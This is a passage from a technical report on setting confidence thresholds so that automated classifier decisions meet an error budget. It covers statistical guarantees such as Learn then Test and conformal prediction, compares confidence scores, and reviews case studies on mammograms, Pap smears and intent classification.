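A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low. If an operator computes it for many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, each threshold tried is another chance for a bad one to pass. The repeated testing causes this problem, and taking the threshold from the calibration set doesn't matter much. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that an operator may use, say, the 500th-highest calibration score as the threshold, provided they chose that rank in advance and count errors only among the 499 cases above it.

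The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. This keeps the chance that any bound is too low at δ or less. It also raises each bound, and the table shows the effect at an overall confidence of 95%.

| Thresholds tried | δ for each | Bound for 10 errors in 500 | Error-free cases for 95% accuracy | Error-free cases for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
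| 1 | 0.05 | 3.4% | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 104 | 528 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 4.5% | 117 | 597 |
| 315 | 0.00016 | 5.3% | 171 | 871 |

Gogulapati used the last of these corrections to cover every combination of five confidence scores, 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of combinations tested. Testing all 315 instead of one roughly triples it, which still matters for an operator with only a few hundred labels.

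An operator can avoid the correction by splitting the labelled cases in two, choosing a single threshold on one half and computing its bound on the other. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) reports this version as a stricter check, because halving the data widens the bound.

The following invented results for 1,000 calibration complaints show how the choice of procedure affects the share of complaints that can be automated with an error budget of 3%. The p-value is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 3%. A p-value of at most δ is equivalent to a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of at most 3%.

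| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 250 | 0 | 0% | 0.0005 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 5 | 1.3% | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 0.035 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 0.088 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 0.042 |
| 0.70 | 960 | 28 | 2.9% | 0.49 |

Based on the observed rate alone, the operator would choose a threshold of 0.70 and automate 96% of complaints. With the Bonferroni correction for six thresholds, a p-value has to be at most 0.0083. Only the 0.99 threshold passes, so the operator would automate 25% of complaints.

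### The guaranteed-risk search

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of thresholds tried by using a binary search, which they call selection with guaranteed risk. For m calibration cases, it works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle of the range still under consideration and count the accepted cases and their errors.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound with δ divided by log₂ m, rounded up, which is the number of steps in the search.
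4. If the bound is below the budget, continue among lower thresholds. Otherwise, continue among higher ones.
5. After the last step, return the threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 complaints, the search takes ten steps, so each bound uses δ = 0.005. The search first tests the top 500, where 8 errors give a bound of 3.7%, which is over the budget. It then tests the top 250, where no errors give a bound of 2.1%. This is within the budget, so the search next tests about the top 375, and it ends between 250 and 500.

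The guarantee applies to the returned bound, which can exceed the budget. If the score ranks errors badly, the bound can be far above the budget, so the operator has to check it before using the threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same search to decide when to accept a computer's identification of a molecule.

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's results, the margin between the observed error rate and the budget is wider when fewer cases are accepted. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, which used about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.001, the threshold for a 2% budget accepted 85% of those images, with an observed error rate of 1.60%. On CIFAR-100, the threshold accepted only 20%, or about 1,000 images, with an observed error rate of 1.19%. The error rate on newly accepted CIFAR-100 images was 1.87%, within the budget.

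### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The method makes no assumptions about how good the classifier is, and has three steps:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each one, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the budget.
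3. Use a procedure for multiple tests that keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold to at most δ, and choose among the thresholds that pass.

The operator can choose among the passing thresholds by any criterion, even one measured on the same data used to test them. For example, *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) normally chooses the rule that automates the largest share of cases, but can instead choose the cheapest rule that automates at least 60%.

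Bonferroni's correction would work for the third step, but Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing passes many more thresholds. It tests thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ. In the example, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 pass at δ = 0.05 and 0.90 fails, so the operator uses 0.95 and automates 50% of complaints. Testing stops before it reaches 0.80, which would have passed.

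Fixed-sequence testing can also stop too early if it starts at a very strict threshold, which might accept only 30 cases, too few to pass even without errors. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* uses Bonferroni's correction for this reason. Brom instead skips thresholds that accept too few cases to pass, so for a 5% budget the sequence starts at the first threshold that accepts at least 59 cases.

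Strict risk budgets often leave no usable threshold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* reports that Learn then Test certified 21.3% of the policies it examined at a 5% budget and 76.6% at a 50% budget.

### The Beta rule

The Beta rule, which Barkan and colleagues described in 2023, is Bayesian. Its prior makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. If c of the accepted predictions are correct and e are wrong, the posterior distribution of the accuracy is Beta(c + 1, e + 1). A threshold passes if at least 95% of this distribution lies above the target accuracy, and the operator uses the lowest threshold that passes.

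Brom shows that the Beta rule differs from Learn then Test in two ways. Its starting assumption has the same effect as adding one correct prediction to the data, which hardly matters. More importantly, the rule doesn't stop when a threshold fails. In the example, it rejects 0.90 and goes on to accept 0.80, which raises the automated share from 50% to 90%. But because it tests every threshold at the full 5% without a correction, it doesn't guarantee that the chance of exceeding the budget stays below 5%.

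An operator can run both procedures on the same calibration set and compare the results. The two agreed in most of Brom's samples for some models and disagreed in up to 60% for others. Disagreement was often harmless, but in three combinations of model, target and sample size, the automated share was more than 10 percentage points higher in samples where the procedures disagreed than in the rest. In those three cases, the Beta rule's promise did not hold in 17% to 98% of the samples with disagreement. A jump from 50% to 90%, as in the example, is therefore a reason to collect more labels before relying on the lower threshold.

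### How the rules compare

Brom tested how often each rule misses a target for the accuracy of automated cases, such as 95% or 99%. The true accuracy is normally unknown, so Brom treated a set of labelled cases (2,000 in the main tests) as the whole population. Brom drew a calibration sample from this set, typically of 1,000 cases, chose a threshold with each rule, and computed the accuracy of the automated cases in the full set. This was repeated with 2,000 to 10,000 samples. A rule passed if the accuracy fell clearly below the target in no more than 5% of samples.

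Thresholds chosen by the observed accuracy failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of 190 such evaluations, which covered several tasks and many languages. Thresholds chosen by Learn then Test met it in all 190. Those chosen by the Beta rule failed in one, and six others were too close to the limit to judge. Each cell of the table gives the average automated share, followed by the average percentage of samples in which the accuracy fell short.

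| Model | Evaluations | Observed accuracy | Beta rule | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 65.9% / 29.0% | 49.4% / 1.5% | 47.8% / 1.2% |
| Laya as released | 82 | 27.7% / 47.7% | 16.2% / 2.7% | 8.9% / 1.0% |
| Laya fine-tuned | 90 | 73.7% / 32.1% | 68.6% / 2.4% | 65.2% / 1.7% |

The Beta rule automated more cases on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none. The gain was largest for the weakest model, whose automated share nearly doubled. These averages don't account for the limited number of labelled cases. Brom made 24 comparisons that did, and none of the gains remained statistically clear after correction for the number of comparisons. An operator who is accountable for the error rate has little reason to give up Learn then Test's guarantee for such an uncertain gain.

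Guaranteeing accuracy reduces how much can be automated, especially when the target is high. For Jev on the Portuguese commands, choosing the threshold with Learn then Test instead of the observed accuracy lowered the average share automated from 99.3% to 97.4% with a target of 95%, but from 84.8% to 33.8% with a target of 99%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search lowered the share further, to 96.2% and 15.6% respectively.

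Jev's rounded probabilities make the outcome close to all or nothing, so its average of 33.8% isn't a typical result. In one half of the Portuguese commands, 728 of 1,000 answers had a probability of 1.00, and 724 of them were correct. The error rate was 0.55%, but its upper bound was about 1.3%, so the data don't support a promise that 99% of accepted answers will be correct. That would have required at most two errors among the 728. The Beta rule found no usable threshold in 61% of random splits of these commands.

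The guarantee is worthwhile if avoiding an error justifies the extra reviews. At a target of 99%, choosing the threshold by the Beta rule instead of by observed accuracy added about 14 reviews per avoided error for the fine-tuned Laya and 78 to 92 for Jev. An operator willing to do 20 extra reviews to avoid one error should use the Beta rule with Laya, but a less demanding target would make more sense with Jev.

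In a preregistered analysis, Brom also tested the thresholds on about 3,000 new commands in each of two languages. These came from the same dataset, mostly from a part that the original sample hadn't used. In four of six cases, the rules with a bound missed the accuracy target in at most 3.8% of samples, as expected. In the other two, these rules, including Learn then Test, missed it more often than they should have. The fine-tuned Laya's overall accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original commands to 96.5% on the new ones, which was enough for Learn then Test to miss a 99% target in 30% of samples and the Beta rule in 41%. With Laya's English version, they missed a 95% target in 6.1% and 10.9% of samples, respectively, because its confidence ranked the new commands differently, even though its overall accuracy on them was slightly higher.

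These failures are consistent with the mathematics, because all the guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Even a small difference between the two can push the error rate over the budget. In Brom's tests, typing errors were also enough to make guarantees fail. Gogulapati recommends reporting the budget, the bound and the error rate observed on new cases separately, since they can be far apart. In one of his tests, a rule with a 5% budget had an observed error rate of 2.05% while accepting 84.8% of images.

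### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. The operator chooses an error level ε, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee holds for any classifier, as long as the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely.

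A common version works as follows:

1. For each of the n calibration cases, compute 1 minus the softmax probability of the true label. A high value means that the true label looked unlikely to the classifier.
2. Sort these values in increasing order and take the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

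With 999 calibration complaints and ε = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th smallest value. If that value is 0.88, a set includes every department with a probability of at least 0.12. The complaint about the express rate, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, gets the set {billing}. A complaint with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets a set of two departments.

An appealing rule is to automate a case when its set contains exactly one label. This is another threshold on a softmax score, because with this cut-off the set contains one label when the second-highest probability is below 0.12. With two classes, the rule accepts the same cases as an MSP threshold of 0.88.

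The 95% guarantee covers all sets together, so accuracy among the automated decisions can be below 95%. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 sets contain one label and that 50 sets in total miss the true label. A set that lists every department always includes the true label, so the errors tend to fall on the smaller sets. If all 50 fall on the single-label sets, the error rate among automated cases is 50/700, or 7.1%.

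Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derived the error rate for two classes. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so

error rate of single-label sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

If 20 of the 1,000 sets are empty, only 30 misses remain for the 700 single-label sets, and their error rate is 4.3%. With more than two classes, sets with several labels can also miss the true one, so the formula gives an upper limit on the error rate of single-label sets.

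Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used different and partly incorrect formulas. Their formula is exact when the true label becomes known after every prediction. With a fixed calibration set, the overall miss rate can differ from ε, so the result needs a correction that matters less as the calibration set grows.

An operator can estimate the formula's value on a batch of unlabelled cases by counting the empty and single-label sets. However, adjusting ε can't always produce the desired share of single-label sets, because a smaller ε adds labels to the sets and a larger one leaves more of them empty. On one small dataset, no value of ε gave single-label sets for more than about 40% of cases.

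*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) scores labels in a way that produces more single-label sets, but it still guarantees only the overall error rate. An operator who automates the single-label cases has to check their error rate separately.

### Conformal methods for selected cases

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, control the errors among the selected cases directly. Their method, InfoSP, lets the operator define which sets are useful enough to select. To select sets with at most one label from a batch of m new cases, with an error budget α, it works as follows:

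1. For each case and each label, compute a conformal p-value. This is (1 + the number of calibration cases whose true label looked at least as unlikely) / (n + 1).
2. Take the second-highest p-value of each case. This is the lowest error level at which its set shrinks to one label or none.
3. Sort the cases by this value, from lowest to highest. Find the largest number ℓ for which the ℓth value is at most α × ℓ / m, and select the first ℓ cases.
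4. Build the sets of the selected cases at the error level α × ℓ / m.

Suppose the batch has 1,000 complaints, the budget is 5% and the procedure selects 600. The procedure then builds the sets for those 600 at an error level of 3% instead of 5%. At that level, about 30 sets would miss the true label if sets were built for all 1,000 complaints. Even if all 30 were among the 600 selected, the error rate for the selected complaints would be 5%. The proof is harder than this arithmetic because the same p-values determine both the selection and the sets.

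InfoSP can be too cautious when many cases in the batch have no chance of getting a useful set. A second method, InfoSCOP, first uses part of the calibration set to remove such cases from the batch and from the rest of the calibration set. This helped a lot in some of Gazin and colleagues' tests, but not when they selected every set that ruled out at least one class. In that setting, the smaller calibration set could make the result slightly worse. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops sets for a range of selection rules that contain the true label with the promised probability, given that the case was selected.

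InfoSP's guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test in one respect. InfoSP keeps the error rate within the budget on average over possible calibration sets and batches, so a particular calibration set can still lead to a rate above the budget. Learn then Test limits the chance of that to 5%. A company that sets a threshold once and uses it for a year depends on a single calibration set, so Learn then Test suits it better. InfoSP is a reasonable choice for a company that processes complaints in large batches and regularly draws a new calibration set, because the error rates can then average out.

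## How much the choice of score changes the automated share

Most of these rules for setting a threshold work with any confidence score, so an operator can keep the rule and change only the score. The resulting change in the automated share measures the new score's benefit. In published tests, this change ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than 50 percentage points, but some of the largest gains are partly due to how the researchers set up the test.

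### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison has four steps:

1. Give every score the same cases, in roughly the mix that the system will meet in use.
2. Fix one error budget, below the classifier's overall error rate. With a looser budget, every score lets the operator automate everything.
3. Choose a threshold for each score on the same calibration set and by the same rule.
4. Apply the thresholds to separate test cases, and report the automated share together with the observed error rate.

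The error rate is needed in the last step because a larger automated share may only mean that the threshold let through more errors than the budget allows. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested Jev on 2,000 invented workflow decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. With a 5% error budget and a threshold chosen on the test decisions, Jev automated 13%. With the same score and budget but a threshold chosen on separate data, it automated 17%, and 5.8% of those decisions were wrong.

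A fixed cut-off breaks the third rule. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) compares the accuracy of five decision models on predictions with a probability of at least 0.9. This comparison is useful to a buyer who will use 0.9 without tuning, but a model that rarely reaches 0.9 can look accurate because only its easiest cases pass the cut-off.

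Rafe and Das found that two models gave very different probabilities on CLINC-150, a benchmark with 150 kinds of customer request. The language model Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 96% of requests, so a cut-off of 0.9 would automate nearly all of them. Kev-9B, an open decision model, was right on 85% of the same requests, but its top probability averaged only about 0.47, so the same cut-off would automate at most about half of them. Its built-in temperature of 2.3 came from questions with few options and flattened the probabilities when there were 150. When Rafe and Das instead set the threshold to allow a 5% error rate, Kev-9B automated 61% of requests and Gemma 98%.

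### When a new score brings a new classifier

Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and networks trained to abstain change some predictions as well as the scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that each such method creates its own test set, because it changes which predictions are errors. A method can then get a higher error AUROC by making the classifier worse.

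Suppose the complaint classifier gets 80 of 1,000 complaints wrong and its score has an error AUROC of 0.80. A new method takes the 80 correct predictions with the lowest scores, makes them wrong, and ranks them below everything else. Half of the errors are now trivial to find, so the error AUROC rises to at least 0.90. But the company can't automate any more complaints than before, and the clerks have more mistakes to correct.

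Comparing automated shares avoids this problem, because a method gets credit only for cases that the operator can actually accept.

### AURC and its repair

Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC because it reflects both accuracy and ranking, but combining the two can hide information an operator needs. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives its correct predictions a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4.

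Which model is better can depend on the error rate allowed, which a single area under a curve can't show. By AURC, model A is far better than model B, at 0.05 against about 0.23. If at most 2% of automated predictions may be wrong, B can automate 40% of its predictions without an error, while A can automate none because all its scores are equal. If the limit is 5%, A can automate all of its predictions.

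Real classifiers behave this way too. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But with the MSP as the score, EfficientNet-V2-XL's accuracy on accepted ImageNet images never exceeded 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM's exceeded 95% at every automated share below 50%.

A few confident errors can also raise the AURC a lot. As the threshold falls, an error in first place adds 1 to the error rate, then 1/2, then 1/3. In the earlier table of ten predictions, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 to the AURC of 0.131, and the error in ninth place contributes only 0.021. Moving an error from second place to first would add 0.100, compared with 0.011 for a move from tenth to ninth.

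Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not just accepted ones. The result, which they call generalised risk, is the fraction of all cases that the system both automates and gets wrong. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, and lower is better. For the ten predictions, generalised risk is zero when the system accepts up to three, 10% when it accepts four to eight, and 20% when it accepts nine or ten. The AUGRC is 0.080, and moving an error up by one place always adds 0.010.

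If a is the accuracy and A is the error AUROC,

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

For the ten predictions, this is 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04, or 0.060 + 0.020. A perfect ranking would leave only the second term. Under this formula, the AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or error AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

The AURC doesn't have this property. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the abstention score of Deep Gamblers with an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. This happened because a handful of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. The images in such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so the AURC may be penalising a method for faults in the data. Across 13 scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

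The AUGRC still mixes accuracy with ranking, by design. For the two share-price models it is 0.025 for A and 0.18 for B, so it favors A just as strongly. Traub and colleagues propose it for developing methods not yet tied to an application. For an application with a known limit, they keep the usual measurement at a single threshold. Galil and colleagues likewise call the automated share at the required accuracy the most natural measure.

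### Five scores at one budget

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment follows all four rules. It used one ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, that classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and compared five scores for the same predictions. The first three were the MSP, the entropy and the distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class. The fourth was a logistic regression that combined the MSP and entropy, and the fifth added distance to that regression. Gogulapati used separate sets of 1,000 images to compute the class centres, fit the regressions and provide the calibration labels.

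The table shows the share of test images that each score could automate with a 5% error budget. Each threshold had to pass a Clopper-Pearson bound corrected for all 315 combinations in the experiment. A perfect ranking would have allowed 97.8%.

| Score | Error AUROC | 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
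| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none | none | 62.0% |

The choice among the first three scores made almost no difference to the automated share. MSP and entropy ranked the images in nearly the same order, so combining them added nothing. Adding distance made the result worse at every calibration size. Increasing the number of labels from 250 to 1,000 added 14 percentage points, more than any choice among the first three scores.

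Wrongly classified images were farther from their class centre on average, so distance did carry some information about errors. Adding it to the score did the most harm among the most trusted predictions. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the three-signal score. Among the top 9,000, the counts were 281 and 286. The difference would therefore matter to an operator with a strict limit on errors, but hardly at all to one who automates 90% of cases.

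Gogulapati suggests an untested explanation. The average MSP was 0.981, so most of the confident images lie in a very narrow range, where tiny differences still indicate which are riskier. When a regression adds a distance term of ordinary size, noise in the distance can reorder those images. SIRC, which combines the MSP with features, leaves the MSP's order almost unchanged unless the features look unusual. The method of combining two scores may therefore matter as much as the scores. The three-signal regression gave slightly better calibrated error probabilities than the two-signal one, so an operator choosing between them by ECE would have picked the wrong one.

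With a 10% error budget and 1,000 calibration images, the three-signal score automated 93.8% of images and entropy automated 94.0%. The classifier's overall error rate was only 7.1%, so that budget was too loose to show a difference between the scores.

### Why a noisier score loses twice

A noisier score places more errors among the top-ranked cases, so the operator has to raise the threshold and accept fewer cases. The upper bound on the error rate is then calculated from a smaller sample, so it needs a wider safety margin.

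Both losses appear in the results with 1,000 calibration images. The entropy threshold accepted 846 of them with 15 errors, and the distance threshold accepted 622 with 11, so the observed error rate was 1.8% for both. The distance threshold accepted 224 fewer images at that rate, and the upper bound on its error rate was still higher, at 4.5% compared with 4.0%.

With 250 calibration images and a correction for 315 combinations, a threshold can pass at a 5% budget only if it accepts at most one error. It has to accept at least 171 images with no errors or at least 220 with one. Among the 70% of test images that entropy ranked highest, 0.6% were errors. At that rate, a sample of 175 accepted images (70% of 250) has about a one in three chance of containing no errors. For the three-signal score, the error rate was 1.6% and the chance was about one in sixteen.

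Entropy's result was therefore partly luck, and a different sample of 250 images could easily have left it with no usable threshold either. The contrast between 71% and nothing is real for that sample but exaggerates the usual difference between the scores. An operator with so few labels would gain more from testing fewer combinations than from looking for a better score.

The experiment used one dataset, one training run and a distance that ignores correlations between features. Adding this distance lowered error AUROC by an estimated 0.035 to 0.049. That range comes from resampling the test images, so it doesn't cover how the result might change with a second training run.

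### Large comparisons of image classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues ran the first large test to bring together scores from separate research fields. They compared the MSP with entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, the maximum logit and the Mahalanobis distance, among others. They tested these methods on ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and classes that the network had never seen. The plain MSP ranked best overall by AURC. Traub and colleagues later ranked many of the scores differently on the same benchmark, so the exact order is less certain than the finding that elaborate methods had no consistent advantage.

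Galil and colleagues kept the MSP as the main score and compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images with the highest scores, and 95% accurate on the top 80%. A network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well its scores ranked correct predictions above errors. In some families the larger, more accurate networks had better rankings, and in others they had worse ones.

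Networks trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs, almost always had a higher error AUROC than networks of the same design trained without it. Temperature scaling also consistently raised the error AUROC. It did not do so in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, which had far fewer classes.

Later tests mostly confirm that the MSP is hard to beat on a network that already ranks its errors well. But Cattelan and Silva's success with EfficientNet-V2-XL shows that a bad result may come from the score rather than the network. A buyer who judged that network by its MSP would have rejected a good classifier.

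### Mammograms read without a radiologist

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women to test whether an AI model could read some mammograms alone. They chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested those thresholds on the other half, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

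The model gave each examination a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the model alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual. When setting the thresholds, the researchers required the system to find at least as many cancers as double reading and to recall no more women, instead of using an error budget.

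*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compared eight uncertainty measures and found that only three let the model decide a useful share of examinations while meeting the study's conditions. With the best measure, the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region, the model decided 38.1% of examinations alone. The hybrid system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and both recalled about 24 women per 1,000.

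A simpler system used only the cancer probability for the whole examination, cleared the examinations with the lowest scores and sent the rest to radiologists. It could clear 8.9% of examinations under similar conditions. The increase from 8.9% to 38.1% is only partly due to the score, because the simpler system left all recalls to radiologists. In the other system, the model made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist, so cancers that it found could make up for others that it missed.

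The uncertainty measure separated easy examinations from hard ones. The model's AUROC for distinguishing cancers from healthy cases was 0.96 among confident predictions and 0.87 among uncertain ones, although cancer was about equally common in the two groups. Relying on the confident predictions would have missed only one cancer that radiologists had found. Dense breast tissue was more common among the uncertain examinations, so the saving would be smaller for women with dense breasts.

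All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's equipment. The study counted examinations rather than reading time, so the saving in hours will be less than 38% if the cases left to radiologists take longer than average.

### Pap smears and the first error

Albzour and Lam (2026) report a much larger gain in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. They trained two small vision transformers to sort 917 images of single cells into normal and abnormal, and compared the better one with the average of both. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the pair, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of images that could be accepted before the first error rose from 18.3% with the single network to 72.8% with the pair.

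That measure depends on a single image, the wrong prediction with the highest confidence. The single network's first error came at about the 168th image and the pair's at about the 668th. If the label on the image at 168 were wrong, correcting it would extend the single network's error-free share to its next error. An error budget of 1% would give a steadier comparison, because one confident error wouldn't determine the result.

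Pooling may also have widened the gap between the single network and the pair. Albzour and Lam trained each network five times on different parts of the data and pooled all the test predictions into one ranking, although each run had its own temperature. Pooling raised the single network's AURC from an average of 0.0045 to 0.0072 but barely changed the pair's, from 0.0022 to 0.0020. The results before pooling are stronger evidence of a gap. The pair's AURC was lower in all five runs and, on average, about half the single network's.

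The pair ranked its predictions better than the single network, but it had a higher calibration error (0.034 compared with 0.025) and missed more abnormal cells (14 compared with 10). A missed abnormality is the more dangerous error in screening, but the AURC and the automated share count both kinds of error equally, so an operator should set a separate limit on missed abnormalities. The images also contained nearly three abnormal cells for each normal one, whereas normal cells are the majority in a screening population, so none of the automated shares would apply in a clinic.

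### Intent decisions at a guaranteed error rate

Rafe and Das measured how much of the automated share remains when the operator wants a guarantee. They used 600 requests from CLINC-150 that matched one of the 150 intents and a budget of 5%. They obtained the guarantee using Learn then Test with 50 candidate thresholds, a Bonferroni correction and 90% confidence.

| Model and score | Accuracy | Threshold chosen on the test cases | Guaranteed 5% budget |
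|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.3% | 93% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 94.2% | 97% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, option-token probabilities | 94.0% | 98% | none |

When Rafe and Das chose Jev's threshold on separate data without a guarantee, the share was again 93% and the observed error rate was 4.9%. But the upper bound on that rate was 6.6%, so they couldn't show that the threshold met the budget. The guaranteed threshold had an error rate of 0.9%, so most of the budget went unused. Gemma looked better than Jev until they added the guarantee. Its option-token probabilities were so close to 1 that none of the 50 thresholds separated the safer answers from the rest. A grid with more thresholds near 1 might have done so.

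The score alone had its clearest effect on the workflow decisions, where Rafe and Das obtained scores from one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, in different ways. Its accuracy was 72.5% when it stated a probability for each option and 73.3% when they used the option-token probabilities. With a 5% budget, they could automate 4% of the decisions using the stated probabilities and 42% using the token probabilities. Rounding the token probabilities to two decimals left the share at 42%, so the gain came from a better ranking, not from more distinct values. When the model reasoned before stating its probabilities, the automated share was 10%, at roughly nine times the cost.

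Requiring a guarantee reduced the automated share from 42% to 16.3%, which was still the highest of any model. Jev's guaranteed share was 8.3%, and most models had none. The reference answers for these decisions came from another AI model, whose repeated answers matched only 73.5% of the time. Much of the remaining error is therefore uncertainty that no score could remove.

On four social-science tasks, such as predicting whether an online discussion would turn into personal attacks, hardly any model could automate more than 17% at a 5% budget. On the personal-attacks task, every model that hadn't trained on its labels was between 51% and 59% accurate, so a score had little basis for ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

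Training a classifier could matter more than choosing a score. DeBERTa-v3-large, a text model with under half a billion parameters, got 95.3% of the CLINC-150 requests right after training on labelled examples. Its observed error rate was therefore below 5% without a threshold. A company with enough labelled requests should try this before comparing confidence scores from general models.

Any of these results can fail to hold when the mix of cases changes. Rafe and Das added 200 requests that matched none of the 150 intents. At a threshold that kept errors on the familiar requests near 5%, Jev accepted 92% of the familiar requests but also 31% of the unfamiliar ones. Every accepted unfamiliar request is an error, so about 15% of automated decisions would be wrong. Adding an "out of scope" option and choosing the threshold again reduced the share of unfamiliar requests it accepted to 19.5%.

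That remedy depends on the model using the option. In the contact-centre test, most of the nine decision models recognised only 6% to 27% of the requests that matched no intent, while Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 86.8%.

### Measured changes in the automated share

The next table lists the measured effects of changing the score, including several from earlier sections. The gains can't be ranked because the tests used different datasets and budgets. Most of the thresholds also came from the test cases, so a working system would usually automate less.

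| Change of score | Extra cost | Access needed | Share before | Share after | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP to entropy | none | all class probabilities | 84.8% | 84.8% | Gogulapati: CIFAR-10, 5% budget, guaranteed |
| MSP and entropy, with distance added | reference images and a regression | features | 84.8% | 80.6% | the same test |
| MSP to normalised logits | a few hundred labels for tuning | logits | 0% | 55.3% | Cattelan and Silva: EfficientNet-V2-XL on ImageNet, 2% budget; little or no gain for 26 of 84 networks |
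| MSP to an ensemble of ten | ten training runs and ten passes | training data | 10% | 30% | Rabanser: CIFAR-100, 2% budget, equal accuracy; no gain on CIFAR-10 |
| MSP to checkpoint agreement | 10 to 50 passes | saved copies from training | 10% | 30% | the same test |
| SelectiveNet's own score to MSP | none | class probabilities | 60% | 67% | Feng and colleagues: ImageNet-100, 2% budget |
| Stated probabilities to option-token probabilities | none | token probabilities | 4% | 42% | Rafe and Das: Qwen3.6-27B, workflow decisions, 5% budget |
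| Margin to combined signals | about 3,500 labelled judgements | token probabilities | 63% | 84% | Bachar and colleagues: GPT-4o mini, content moderation, about 6% errors |
| Cancer probability to cancer probability with entropy | a second threshold | probabilities for each region | 8.9% | 38.1% | Verboom and colleagues: mammograms, detection and recall as in double reading; the model could also recall women alone |
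| One network to the average of two | a second network | training data | 18.3% | 72.8% | Albzour and Lam: Pap smears, no observed errors, 917 images |

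## Checking whether a threshold still holds after deployment

Every guarantee about a threshold holds only while new cases resemble the calibration set. An operator has to keep checking that they do, because customers, products and web forms keep changing. These changes can push the error rate above the allowed limit while the system appears to work as before.

### Two ways a threshold fails

Suppose a threshold of 0.90 automates 600 of the 1,000 complaints in the calibration set, with 12 errors (2%). The table compares this with three invented results for 1,000 later complaints.

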